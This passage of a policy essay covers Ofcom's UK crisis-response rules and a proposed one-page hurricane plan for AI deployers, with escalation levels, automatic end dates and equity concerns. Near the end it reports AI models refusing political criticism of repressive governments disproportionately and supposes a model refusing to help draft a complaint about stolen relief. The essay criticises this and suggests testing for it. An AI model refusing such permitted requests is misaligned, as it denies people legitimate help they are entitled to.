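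Britain's rules are more detailed and, in some ways, narrower. Ofcom, the communications regulator, proposed crisis measures in June 2025 and confirmed them a year later. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional situation that seriously threatens people in the UK, where the threat is highly likely to have come from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content. Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) went before Parliament in June, which gave either house 40 days to reject the text. If neither does, Ofcom formally issues the measures, and they take effect 21 days later.

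A company in scope must write a protocol that states which signs of a crisis it will watch for, who will respond and what they will do. It must also analyze its response once the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies make these decisions themselves, and neither Ofcom nor the government can declare a crisis for them. They don't have to publish the protocol or the analysis, but Ofcom can request the analysis.

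These rules would not have required a hurricane plan, because Ofcom left out environmental disasters that have no direct link to illegal or harmful content. It also left out fraud, on the grounds that fraud is a constant problem that needs routine measures. The reasoning about fraud fits the contractor fraud that follows a flood for years, but not a fake appeal in the week of the storm, which depends on the event and soon becomes useless.

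Several groups asked Ofcom to include generative AI in its measures. Ofcom replied that an AI service may have to follow them if it works as a "user-to-user" service, where people can see what others post or share. A private conversation with a chatbot normally wouldn't qualify. Even then, the measures apply only to services with enough risk of terrorism, hate, threats, foreign interference or similar harms.

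Preparing would not cost much. Ofcom estimates that a large service would spend £4,600 to £10,900 on writing the protocol and £2,600 to £10,100 on training its team, or at most £21,000 before any crisis. Analysis after the crisis would cost another £7,000 to £25,000. These sums exclude the cost of moderators putting aside other work during the crisis, which Ofcom thinks is proportionate to the risk.

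Ofcom accepts that some companies may put speed ahead of accuracy and wrongly remove more posts. It doesn't recommend this, but it considers the higher risk of wrongful removals likely to be proportionate because crises are rare and the danger is serious. The rarity of crises limits how often these errors happen, but doesn't make them less harmful to someone who needs help during a crisis. Ofcom gives no estimate of how many errors it would accept.

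### A one-page plan for a hurricane

A deployer could fit its plan on one page. The version below combines Ofcom's written signs and named decision-makers with end dates. The numbers are suggested starting points that a deployer should adjust to its own data.

| | Level 1: prepare | Level 2: watch and slow down | Level 3: block more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A government issues a hurricane watch, or its equivalent, for an area with 100,000 people or a tenth of a country's population | The storm hits such an area, or aid applications open afterwards | Reviewers confirm that one type of misuse has at least doubled per request, and a trial run suggests that at least one in five extra blocks would be correct |
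| Who activates it | The safety officer on duty, alone | Starts automatically | The head of safety and a colleague from outside the safety team |
| Measures | Show official aid links, call in reviewers, load tested scam examples, begin a trial run of a stricter threshold | Review a daily sample, limit near-identical appeals, return drawings for requests for photorealistic storm damage | Lower the blocking threshold for that type of misuse only |
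| When it lapses | After 7 days if the storm misses, otherwise with Level 2 | After 14 days | After 3 days, unless new evidence supports a renewal |

At every level, people can still get help with aid forms and insurance claims, check suspicious messages, translate official warnings, report on scams and write fundraising appeals. Writing this list down matters because reviewers under pressure may otherwise treat every request about the storm as suspicious.

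Someone outside the safety team has to approve any extension of a temporary restriction. Within 30 days after the restriction ends, that person also reviews a sample of blocked requests in each language and publishes the restriction's start and end dates and the number of errors found.

The deployer starts Level 2 without evidence of a surge because its measures are mild and the forecast is too uncertain to wait for. Level 2 starts again when aid applications open, since identity theft produces far more disaster complaints than fake charities do. Dishonest contractors may not appear until months later, so the plan relies on the deployer's year-round systems to deal with them.

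### Three ways the plan could fail

Suppose a storm strengthens quickly and US forecasters issue a hurricane watch at eleven on a Friday night. They issue watches about 48 hours before they expect the first damaging winds, so if the duty officer acts within an hour, the company has most of two days to prepare. Fraudsters may start earlier, as they did before Katrina, but a short delay at Level 1 is acceptable because most victims will not be looking for aid yet. If the officer misses the alert, Level 2 still starts when the storm hits.

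Level 3 is the most likely to come late, because reviewers must collect a sample of 400 requests and then spend nearly seven hours reading it. The trial run begins at Level 1 so that reviewers may already have the sample when a surge appears. The Haifa case points to another kind of delay, in which a company activates its protocol promptly but nothing reaches the people who can act. A rehearsal in spring should therefore follow a few invented scam requests through to a reviewer's decision.

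The plan could also stay on almost permanently. The Atlantic hurricane season lasts 183 days, and each storm can trigger Level 2 for 14 days at landfall and another 14 when aid opens, so seven well-spaced storms would cover the whole season. Including Pacific typhoons could keep Level 2 running somewhere for most of the year. To limit this, the measures should apply only to requests about the affected place, and Level 2 should run for no more than 90 days a year for any one place. After that, the deployer has to drop the measures or justify them as permanent rules.

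Automatic end dates matter because staff have little reason to end a restriction themselves. If they lift it and a scam follows, people will blame them, but hardly anyone will notice if they leave it in place. Meta still had Israel under its crisis protocol 20 months after the attack that prompted it. The designation may have been reasonable, since war had continued for much of that time. But when a protocol lasts that long, staff can no longer treat it as a sign that something unusual is happening.

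Unequal treatment of countries is the hardest failure to prevent. A plan that starts when American newspapers cover a storm would protect Florida before Haiti, so this plan relies on official warnings. It also has to cover typhoons and cyclones, which are the same kind of storm as hurricanes. Dominica, with about 70,000 people, could never meet a fixed minimum of 100,000, so a tenth of a country's population also meets the minimum.

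The help available during the same kind of event can vary by country. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel during the 2025 war but none in Iran. OpenAI's live vote counts and Anthropic's banners covered the United States and Brazil, while voters in most other countries had to rely on ordinary answers and web searches. To prepare for a storm in Haiti, a deployer has to find working official links and reviewers who read Haitian Creole before the storm season starts.

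If it has no such reviewers, it should not use Level 3 in that language, because it can't tell how many legitimate requests it would refuse. Leaving Level 3 off protects survivors from wrongful blocks but leaves them more exposed to scams. The milder limits on near-identical messages would still help, since software can count copies in any language.

Models may also treat countries differently before any crisis measure begins. In July 2026, the Oversight Board found that popular AI models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests for political criticism of repressive governments as of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). After a storm, a model could refuse to help someone write a complaint that officials stole relief supplies. A deployer can check for this by running the same legitimate requests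 for a dozen countries, changing only the names of places and officials, and comparing refusal rates.
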